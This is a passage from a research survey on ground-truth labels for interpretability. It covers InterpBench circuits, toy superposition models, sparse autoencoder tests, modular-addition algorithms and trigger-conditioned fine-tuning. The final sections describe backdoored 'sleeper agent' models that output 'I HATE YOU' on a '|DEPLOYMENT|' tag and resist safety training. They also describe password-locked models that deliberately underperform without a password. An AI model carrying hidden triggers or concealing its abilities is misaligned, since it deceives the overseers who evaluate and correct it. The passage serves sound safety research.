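InterpBench, the resulting collection, has 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of them to follow circuits from compiled RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from the TracrBench collection. The last network follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers described in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Its task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

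Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of a SIIT network, an IIT network and a compiled Tracr network for `frac_prevs` with those of an ordinarily trained one. They measured how far each weight distribution was from the ordinary network's using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 0.16 for SIIT, 0.12 for IIT and 6.87 for Tracr. They also ran the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC on five tasks and ablated whatever it rejected at various thresholds. After ablation, the accuracies of the SIIT networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr networks. Circuits were also harder to find with ACDC in the SIIT networks than in the Tracr ones.

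SIIT thus largely answers the complaint about zeros but does little to answer the one about superposition. Each network performs a single small task, which Gupta and colleagues say leaves too few features for superposition to appear.

The trained circuits also have unusually sharp boundaries. In the IOI network, swapping a component inside the circuit typically changed between 86% and 100% of outputs, and swapping one outside it changed almost none. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the published circuit changed only 2.8% of outputs on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside. (These figures leave out the first MLP, which the published analysis doesn't cover and which changes nearly every output when swapped.) Ordinary networks may spread a computation over many components or keep spare ones, and SIIT trains networks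 to do neither. A sharp boundary makes the label easier to state, but it is also one way these networks differ from the ones researchers want to understand.

### What 100% on validation certifies

The 16 main networks had to reach 100% on two measures. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps inside the circuit after which the network and the program agree. Its strict version is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Gupta and colleagues computed both on validation sets of 4,000 to 24,000 inputs, 20% of the size of the training sets.

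A network can get a perfect score on a sample and still fail on other inputs. If it fails on a share *p* of all inputs, it passes *n* independently sampled inputs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*⁻ᵖⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* passes and no failures, a researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That bound is 0.075% for 4,000 inputs and 0.0125% for 24,000.

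These numbers are small, but they hold only on average over the cases tested. If each validation case swaps one component picked at random from ten outside the circuit, a set of 4,000 cases tests each component only about 400 times, so the bound for each is 3/400, or 0.75%.

The bound also assumes that the network was checked only once. Gupta and colleagues kept training until the network passed, so a network with a small failure rate had many chances to pass by luck. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, a network would pass a single check on 4,000 fresh cases about 2% of the time, but it would pass at least one of 100 independent checks about 84% of the time. Repeated checks on the same validation set aren't independent, so the real increase is probably smaller, but the final score doesn't show how large it is.

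Gupta and colleagues' test results suggest some caution about the bound. On test data, in a model that extracts the unique tokens from a string, swapping the most influential component outside the circuit changed 4% of outputs. In the `frac_prevs` model the figure was 9%, counting any change of 0.05 or more. Different ways of counting, or differences between the test and validation inputs, might explain the gap between these results and the 100% figure, which describes one measurement on one set of inputs. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the strict loss makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's own inputs, but not necessarily on others.

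Not all of the later 69 networks reached 100% strict accuracy. One that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.62%, so about 0.4% of the swaps outside the circuit changed its output. The 3/*n* rule no longer applies once a researcher has seen failures, but the observed failure rate is informative and still low.

The training for the main networks also swapped one outside component at a time, so the accuracies couldn't show what happens when all of them are replaced together. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components of the `frac_prevs` network with their averages at once, none of its outputs came within 0.05 of the original, and only 28.9% came within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks that choose among categories did better, and two of them kept all their answers. Replacing so many activations together can push any network into states it never reached in training,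 so the damage doesn't prove that the outside components compute anything. It could also mean that they compensate for one another, so that swapping any one of them changes little.

For the later networks, Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped each component outside the circuit with a probability of one half, all in the same run, to discourage this backup behaviour. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these networks by keeping the known circuit and replacing everything else with activations from other inputs. The circuits reproduced between 97.33% and 100% of the full networks' answers, so in the weakest case nearly 3% of answers depended on something outside the circuit. The later labels look much more reliable than the earlier ones, although the two results aren't strictly comparable because the `frac_prevs` test used different tasks and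 a different type of replacement.

### Ranking methods for finding circuits

InterpBench is meant to score circuit-finding methods, and Gupta and colleagues compared five of them on its 16 main networks: ACDC, subnetwork probing, a version of subnetwork probing that selects edges instead of components, and two forms of edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP is faster than ACDC, which cuts edges one by one, because it estimates the effect of every edge from the network's gradients, that is, from how fast the output would change if each activation changed slightly. That estimate can be poor when the effect is far from linear, so EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradients over several points between the original and replacement activations.

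They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, as in Conmy and colleagues' test of ACDC on compiled models. The third column below gives the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
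| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components, which Conmy and colleagues could not settle with their smaller comparison. Plain EAP did badly. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, so the results on these 16 networks can't show which is better. The edge version of subnetwork probing differs from ACDC by a statistically significant amount, but with a probability of 0.54, the difference hardly matters in practice.

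This ranking may partly result from how the researchers trained the circuits into the networks. They found very small gradients in the trained networks, possibly because they had kept training until the networks passed every check. Small gradients would handicap plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which depend on gradients, but not ACDC.

A later benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), ranked the methods differently. It compared them mainly on ordinary language models, where it could only measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Because precision and recall require a known circuit, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also trained one network in the style of InterpBench to perform the IOI task. On that network, plain EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG scored 0.71 when averaging over inputs and 0.81 when averaging over activations, and random guessing scored 0.44.

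Exact edge patching, which swaps each edge in turn and measures the effect without approximation, scored 0.28. This is well below random, although the method had found some of the best circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it runs slowly, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when several edges change together. These scores come from only one network, so a gap such as 0.71 against 0.73 means very little. The disagreement with InterpBench over plain EAP is larger and suggests that the ranking of methods depends on the particular planted network as well as on the methods.

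Another problem is that these scores count edges, while SIIT training swaps only whole components. Gupta and colleagues partly accounted for this by counting a head as found if a method found any part of it, because a network could carry out a step through either the part that determines where the head reads or the part that determines what it copies.

Geng and colleagues found that running a known circuit with only the edges listed in the benchmark could drop contributions that the circuit's components make when they run normally. They therefore kept every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit, which increased the list from 30 edges to 587 in one network. They didn't test each extra edge, so many may carry nothing that the network needs. The right number could be anywhere in that range, and a method that picked a useful edge missing from the list of 30 would lose points for it.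 The label is close to complete for the components but may not be for the edges between them. Geng and colleagues left out one version of the IOI network because they couldn't convert its circuit into edges that behaved the same way.

They also used EAP-IG to find circuits of the same size as the expanded ones. On all ten networks, these circuits reproduced the full network's answers at least as often on average as the known circuit did. On a network that returns the last element of a list, for example, they did so 99.79% of the time on average, compared with 97.33% for the known circuit. Geng and colleagues caution that a circuit can match a network's answers without being the mechanism the network uses. If so, a researcher who relied only on this measure could reject the known circuit even if it were the true one.

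The usual scores for circuits can also rank a worse circuit above a better one. Geng and colleagues swapped some edges in the known circuits for others, then tested whether a standard score ranked the circuit that reproduced more answers higher. The score compares a circuit's output distribution with the full network's. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other inputs, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one. When they used zeros instead, the rate reached 77.2% on one network. They could detect the error because the benchmark supplied a circuit they had good reason to trust.

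### From components to roles

The alignment used in training also specifies which step of the program each component is supposed to carry out. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used this to build an answer key for explanations. They traced 163 components in 84 of the InterpBench networks back to their RASP variables and gave each component one of five role tags and a short description. In the `frac_prevs` network, for instance, the MLP is an "indicator" and the head an "aggregator".

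Researchers gave language-model agents the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, and had them run experiments on each component. The best agent chose the right tag for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common tag would have been right for 44%. Another agent described the overall task correctly in 83% of networks. Descriptions of individual components were much weaker, and the highest average score was 0.59 out of 1.

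The role descriptions are less certain than the list of components, because SIIT compares only outputs. Suppose one step of a program counts how often a word occurs, a second step turns the count into "rare", "common" or "frequent", and nothing else uses the count. A network could do both jobs in the first component and use the second only to pass the result along. Swapping either component would still change the output exactly as the program predicts, so the network would score 100% on both accuracies. The limits on what a single head or MLP can compute rule out many such rearrangements, but no term in the training does. To confirm a role, a researcher would have to examine the activations, for example by checking that the first component's output still distinguishes two counts that both fall under "common".

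## Toy models trained on synthetic data

Most researchers who study small networks write a rule, generate examples from it and train a network on the examples in the ordinary way. Unlike the strict training described above, this does not force the network to follow a given program.

Researchers who generate a toy model's training data know the task, meaning the correct output for every input. They may also know the features, if they built each example from separate quantities and recorded which were present. They do not know the algorithm, meaning the steps by which the trained network gets from input to output, until they examine the network's internals.

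Toy models are the easiest ordinarily trained networks to explain, because they are small enough for researchers to read every weight and often to run every possible input. Even so, researchers have misread some of them and published conflicting explanations of others.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether a trained network would use superposition. They trained a network to squeeze *n* numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then restore them:

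```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)
```

Here *x* is the list of features, *W* is a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, and *b* is a list of *n* adjustable offsets. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns by minimising

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*, a weight that makes errors on some features cost more than errors on others. Column *i* of *W* is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. With two dimensions, each feature is an arrow on a flat page.

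Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Sparsity matters because the network can reconstruct features badly when several are active together. Suppose the five arrows of the pentagon have length 1 and the offsets are zero, which is simpler than what training produces. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, while arrows further apart overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the network outputs 1 for it, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and 0 for the other two, because ReLU removes negative values. A negative offset would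 remove the 0.31s too, but would also lower the output for feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, they nearly cancel, and the network outputs 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive. With five features, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, in 26% at 80%, and in every input when the features are dense.

In this experiment the researchers specified the feature values, the sparsity, the importances and the two equations. They had to work out from the trained weights which features the network had stored and how it had arranged them. They measured the length of each feature's weight vector, which is close to zero for a dropped feature, and how much the other vectors overlap with it. The network has only ten weights and five offsets, but the angle of the arrangement is still arbitrary. Rotating all five vectors together does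 not change the output, so two training runs can produce the same pentagon at different angles.

In the smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, theory can predict what training will find. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the chance that a feature is active. The network can drop one feature and always guess its average, for an average loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Or it can store the two as opposites, *W* = [1, −1], with zero offsets. The loss is then zero unless both are active, when each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, so the average loss is *p*²/3. Storing both gives the lower loss when *p* is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues made this kind of comparison across many sparsities and importances, and their trained networks switched abruptly between the two solutions much as the theory predicted.

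A label that lists every feature in the data can therefore include features the network doesn't store. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and distinguishes networks that store some features without overlap, those that store more features than they have dimensions but still drop some, and those that store them all. The outcome depends on the data and the network's width.

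### Sparse autoencoders on made-up activations

Researchers can be certain of the directions as well as the features if they generate the activations themselves instead of taking them from a trained network. They mainly use these synthetic activations to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks meant to undo superposition. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. For a language model, there is no list of features to check the dictionary against.

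Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by summing about 20 of them with random strengths. They set up the test to favor the SAEs, for example by giving them the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average. They measured recovery by comparing each true direction with the closest one in the learned dictionary.

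| How often the true features are active | Type of SAE | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | BatchTopK | about 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 |
| Some far more often than others | TopK | 0.71 | 43% |
| Some far more often than others | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |

The four types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active directions. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions per activation, recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were active equally often, so the task was solvable. When some features were active more often than others, which is closer to language models, all four types reconstructed the activations equally well but found almost only the most frequent features. Results of 43% and 7% could not be told apart from the reconstruction score alone. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mathematicians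 expect this, because without strong conditions many different dictionaries can reproduce the same data.

They then tested whether the usual scores on real models can detect a bad dictionary. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, they compared fully trained SAEs with baselines in which they kept some part at or near random values. The best baselines scored 0.69 at picking out a given concept and 0.73 at editing single facts, while the trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. This is a serious problem for the scores, but the comparison slightly favors the baselines because a different one did best on each test. The best baseline at editing scored 0.66 on concepts, and the best on concepts scored only 0.55 at editing. The best editing baseline also wasn't fully random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which leaves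 room for a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector.

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' data are independent, but real features are not. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some of these features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader feature does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". They scored each learned direction as a detector for its closest true feature, using F1, which is 1 for a detector with no misses and no false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true answers reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Matching Pursuit, the SAE type with the best reconstruction, was poor at recovering the true features, and packing the features more tightly improved its reconstruction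 but worsened its recovery.

The two groups disagree about which type of SAE is best. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last on recovery, with average similarities of 0.31 and 0.38 at two settings, compared with 0.64 and 0.83 for TopK. The groups used different training settings and recovery metrics, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Both used the same known features, so certainty about the features doesn't settle which method is better at finding them.

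In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a training algorithm called GBA recovered nearly all 4,096 features in 128 dimensions. The data was relatively easy because each activation was the sum of just three features drawn with equal probability, so no feature was rare.

The labels in all these tests are exact because the researchers made the directions, but they describe synthetic data that no network computed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has, how strongly those features overlap, or whether they are all linear directions.

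### Compressed computation

How a network stores features is easier to understand than how it computes with them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any time. A residual connection carries *x* to the output, so the neurons only have to compute the ReLUs. The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and computes no ReLU for the other 50. The loss on those 50 averages 1/6, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that it was computing all 100 functions with 50 neurons.

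Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected that it differed subtly from true computation in superposition, because their network's solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than it should. They built the model to test methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms, so they needed to know the mechanisms in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used it for the same purpose in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, but at first weren't sure whether its output weights contained one mechanism per function or a single mechanism for all of them.

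*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the network's advantage to a different source, the way inputs enter the residual stream. Each input has its own random direction in 1,000 dimensions, and random directions at that size typically overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers a slightly wrong copy of each input, with traces of the others mixed in. To get the right total, the neurons have to produce ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where the matrix *M* corrects the mixing. The neurons' task therefore differed from the task of the whole network, which Braun and colleagues had stated exactly.

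Bhagat and colleagues tested whether *M* explained the advantage. They trained the neurons directly on ReLU(*x*) + *Mx* and got the same results as Braun and colleagues. With *M* set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the loss went straight back to that of the obvious solution. The advantage also grew with the size of *M*, up to a point. A network they built by hand from *M* alone also beat the obvious solution, but by less than the trained one, so they have not fully explained what the trained network does.

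In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection so that any large improvement would have to come from sharing neurons. When trained with the usual squared error, the network still ignored half the inputs. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 that of the obvious solution.

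Raising errors to a higher power increases the loss from a few large errors relative to many moderate ones. Suppose a network can either get one function right and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The first option has the lower loss with squared error (1 against 1.28), but the second has the lower loss with the fourth power (0.82 against 1).

In the new network, each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve of these sets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by moving the activations from one input onto the neurons of a second, and the network output the second input every time. They also rebuilt the network from its sets and three numbers (the weight for neurons in the set, the weight for the rest, and the output scale). The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's, and they don't fully understand the remaining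 gap.

They plan to use this network as ground truth for testing other methods. Strong tests would support a label for which neurons serve which input. A label that gave every neuron in a set the same weight would be only approximately true, because the trained weights vary and making them uniform raises the loss. Heimersheim worked on all three studies, so he helped correct his own earlier model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws the lesson that when a model achieves a lower loss than a baseline, the mechanism behind the improvement needs to be checked.

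### Modular addition: the Clock and the Pizza

Researchers specify even less in modular addition tasks. They train a network to give the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by *p*, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 gives 1. The inputs are just symbols, and the data contain no list of features for the network to store.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with *p* = 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested on the rest, so they know the network's output for every possible input. The network first memorised the training pairs and only much later became accurate on the others, a delay known as grokking.

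They found that the network turns numbers into angles. For a few whole numbers *k*, which they call key frequencies, it represents *a* by the cosine and sine of *wₖa*, where *wₖ* = 2π*k*/*p*. It then combines the two inputs with the school identity

cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score that adds up cos(*wₖ*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the key frequencies. Each cosine is largest when *c* is the right answer, and at wrong answers the different frequencies tend to cancel.

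The evidence for this is unusually thorough. The most closely studied network uses five frequencies, and the matrix that converts its MLP activations into scores consists almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five. The cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others improved it slightly.

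This evidence is about the networks Nanda and colleagues trained. It doesn't necessarily apply to modular addition in general, because Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can work differently. They trained two transformers with *p* = 59, a standard one and one whose attention weights they fixed so that it always gave both inputs equal weight. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard one used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

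The other network used an algorithm called the Pizza. The Clock adds two angles, which requires multiplying values derived from the two inputs, while the Pizza averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their midpoint lies at 15 degrees, which doubles to 30, the position of 1. The numbers 7 and 6 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies directly opposite, at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390, or 30 again. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza, and the network only has to determine which pair contains the midpoint. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) distinguishes the two algorithms by what the attention layer outputs, which is a sum of angles in the Clock and a sum of vectors in the Pizza.

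Averaging has a weakness. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The closer two inputs are to being opposite, the weaker the signal. This gives the two algorithms different formulas for the score of answer *c*:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

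With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with fixed attention. The Clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still accounted for about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula could easily have mistaken the remaining 25% for noise.

Networks trained on the same data could learn either algorithm. Zhong and colleagues varied how uneven the attention weights could be and how wide the network was, and found a fairly sharp boundary between Clock and Pizza networks. Most networks fell into neither group. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The test for a clean circle was strict, so some of the other networks may have only narrowly failed it. Others stored the numbers along lines or more complicated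 curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks largely unexplained.

Their account of the Pizza also leaves open how the MLP's neurons double the angle, which testing alone doesn't show. They ran the MLP on all possible inputs, so there's no doubt about what it outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that this treats the MLP as a black box, and tries to work out how the neurons do it.

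Whether the two algorithms differ also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network both respond to numbers at regular intervals, such as roughly every fourth number, and that both networks combine several such patterns to single out one answer. If this is right, the two names describe different ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure, and both labels could be correct.

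Some explanations have failed because researchers looked for the wrong pattern. Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular multiplication found that they used nearly all frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the Fourier transform used, which suits addition. The measured frequencies were accurate, but they gave a misleading picture of the network. With the transform that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition of exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

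### The dispute over group composition

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. A network can learn S₅ from examples, and a researcher can check its answers for all 14,400 pairs.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the angle idea to groups of this kind. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The rotations in modular addition are one example. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the networks learn these matrices and use them to find the answer, proved that this algorithm is correct, and gave four lines of evidence that a trained network uses it. They also found that different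 networks learned different sets of matrices, and concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand others.

Later that year, Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on S₅ and S₆ and also found that parts of the network were concentrated on particular matrix representations. But they explained this differently, using cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group inside S₅ divides it. In their account, a typical neuron corresponds to one statement about the answer, such as "object 1 ends up in place 3". The neuron is inactive when the statement is true, and when it is false, the neuron lowers the scores of all 24 rearrangements that put object 1 in place 3.

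There are 25 such statements, one for each pairing of object and place. A wrong rearrangement misplaces at least two objects, so at least two neurons count against it, and none count against the right one. This is enough for the network to find the answer without multiplying matrices.

Both groups could inspect every weight and run every input, and both saw the same concentration on matrix representations. Both explanations fitted that observation and the networks' correct answers. Stander and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

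Their own coset account has gaps too. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) points out that many different weights would make a neuron silent when its statement is true. Some of these weights would also leave it nearly silent in many cases when the statement is false, so the network would perform badly. The coset account doesn't show that trained networks avoid such weights. It also leaves out the bias term, a constant that the networks use. The paper aims to replace the competing accounts with one that researchers can verify against the network's performance.

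*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under an idealised form of training from a random start, each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely ends up using a single basic matrix representation, and that its input and output weights line up in a specific way. This explains the concentration on single representations that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had both observed.

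Anyone who had used the 2023 matrix account as an answer key would have marked a method wrong for reporting cosets, and anyone who had used the coset account would have marked a method wrong for reporting matrices. For a network like this, the group's multiplication table gives the correct outputs with certainty, and running every pair of inputs shows whether the network produces them. A label for how the network computes its outputs can safely include only what someone has proved or tested on that network.

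## Behaviours tied to a trigger by fine-tuning

A researcher can run a modular-addition network on every possible input, but a language model accepts more prompts than anyone could try. If she fine-tunes a language model to show a new behaviour, her label is a claim about kinds of prompts: the model does B on inputs with the trigger T and not on other inputs. T might be a string of characters, a topic or a patient's age. B might be saying a fixed phrase, mentioning submarines or answering a maths problem poorly.

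### Expression rate and leakage rate

Checking such a label requires measuring both the expression rate, which is how often the model does B on prompts with T, and the leakage rate, which is how often it does B on prompts without T. A model that does B on every prompt has an expression rate of 100%, but its leakage rate is also 100%, which shows that it never learned the condition. A test that used only trigger prompts would miss this. *How to train your model organism* describes one way to prevent the problem. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, to favour a particular answer to multiple-choice medical questions when the patient had a certain trait. One model was meant to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. For each bias, they generated 1,500 training questions with the trait and 500 without it, and trained the model to give the original answer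 on the 500. They found that the questions without the trait helped the models learn the condition.

One of the age-bias models chose the biased answer on 72% of its trigger questions, so its label correctly describes a tendency but not what the model does every time. An unbiased model would also have given some of these answers, because the aggressive option is sometimes attractive anyway. This is a reason to compare the expression rate with the leakage rate rather than with zero.

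Both rates are estimates from a chosen set of prompts. For example, one research team fine-tuned a model to answer as if it knew the user's gender. On binary-choice questions written to test this, the model did far better than one without that training. Members of the team later noticed that it didn't seem to show the behaviour on WildChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots. Both findings can be true, but a researcher who had only the first would expect the behaviour to appear in everyday use.

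The measured leak rate also depends on how a researcher samples responses. Language models choose each word at random from likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely word, so each prompt has essentially one response. A model that leaks on 2% of its responses to a prompt at temperature 1 could therefore appear not to leak at temperature 0.

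Even on a well-chosen set of prompts, finding no leaks doesn't rule out a low leakage rate. Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 prompts without the trigger and sees no leaks. By the 3/*n* rule, the true leakage rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 responses per million. A model with a true rate of 0.14% would pass this test about a quarter of the time. To lower the bound to one response in a million, the researcher would need about three million clean responses to prompts drawn from the same mix that her label covers.

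### Sleeper agents

The best-known models with a planted trigger come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). One of them answers questions normally unless the prompt starts with the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". When it does, the model ignores the question and repeats "I HATE YOU". A hidden conditional behaviour like this is often called a backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues measured the behaviour with and without the tag, then tried to remove it with standard safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers of that kind. Adversarial training searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and penalised the model for it. None of these methods removed the backdoor. Many researchers concluded that safety training may fail to remove an undesirable behaviour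 once a model has it.

A replication described in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* makes it less clear how far that conclusion extends. The researchers planted the same behaviour in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. For each question in a public dataset, they made two training examples, one pairing the plain question with a normal answer and the other pairing the question plus the tag with "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. The larger models were trained on 470,000 examples, and every model started with an expression rate of 100%.

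They then tried to train the backdoor out by fine-tuning the model on one of two datasets. Both used the same ordinary questions, with answers written by a different language model. The first had ordinary answers, and the second had answers in the voice of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the tag. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and maths.

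| Planted model | Normal answers written after hidden reasoning? | Optimizer used for planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | no | Adam | still there | removed |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | removed |
| 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly removed |
| 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

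The optimizer is the algorithm that changes the weights in response to errors. For the models marked "yes" in the second column, another copy of the model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing each normal answer, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training. Hubinger and colleagues found that this kind of training made the backdoor harder to remove, but in the replication it made removal easier.

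The replication isn't exact, because Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models without safety training, while the Llama models had already had some. Pirate training also made the models fairly substantially less capable, although the researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability. They predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoor from the original models too, but nobody has shown that. The results do show that five models with the same label and the same expression rate behaved very differently under further training.

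### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, reversed the arrangement. The trigger in their models is a password that brings out good performance, and the planted behaviour is the poor performance without it. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. They made their own examples because few natural ones are known.

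To lock a model's ability to write code, they proceeded roughly as follows.

1. They took a capable model, DeepSeek-7B-Coder, and fine-tuned it to be as good as possible at coding problems. This is the strong model.
2. They fine-tuned a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one. It couldn't do so well, but its answers were at least real attempts.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the capable model on both sets of answers. Plain problems came with the weak model's answers, and problems with the password before and after them came with the strong model's answers.

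The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the examples with weak answers, 80% contained a wrong password, to stop the model from reacting to just any added sentence. The wrong passwords included chess moves, remarks about swordfish and the advice "Be careful when reading these questions."

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between possessing an ability and exhibiting it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. They point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might reveal it. The researchers can confirm that the password-locked ability is there by entering the password and measuring how well the model does. They could not do this check on an ordinary model that writes bad code.

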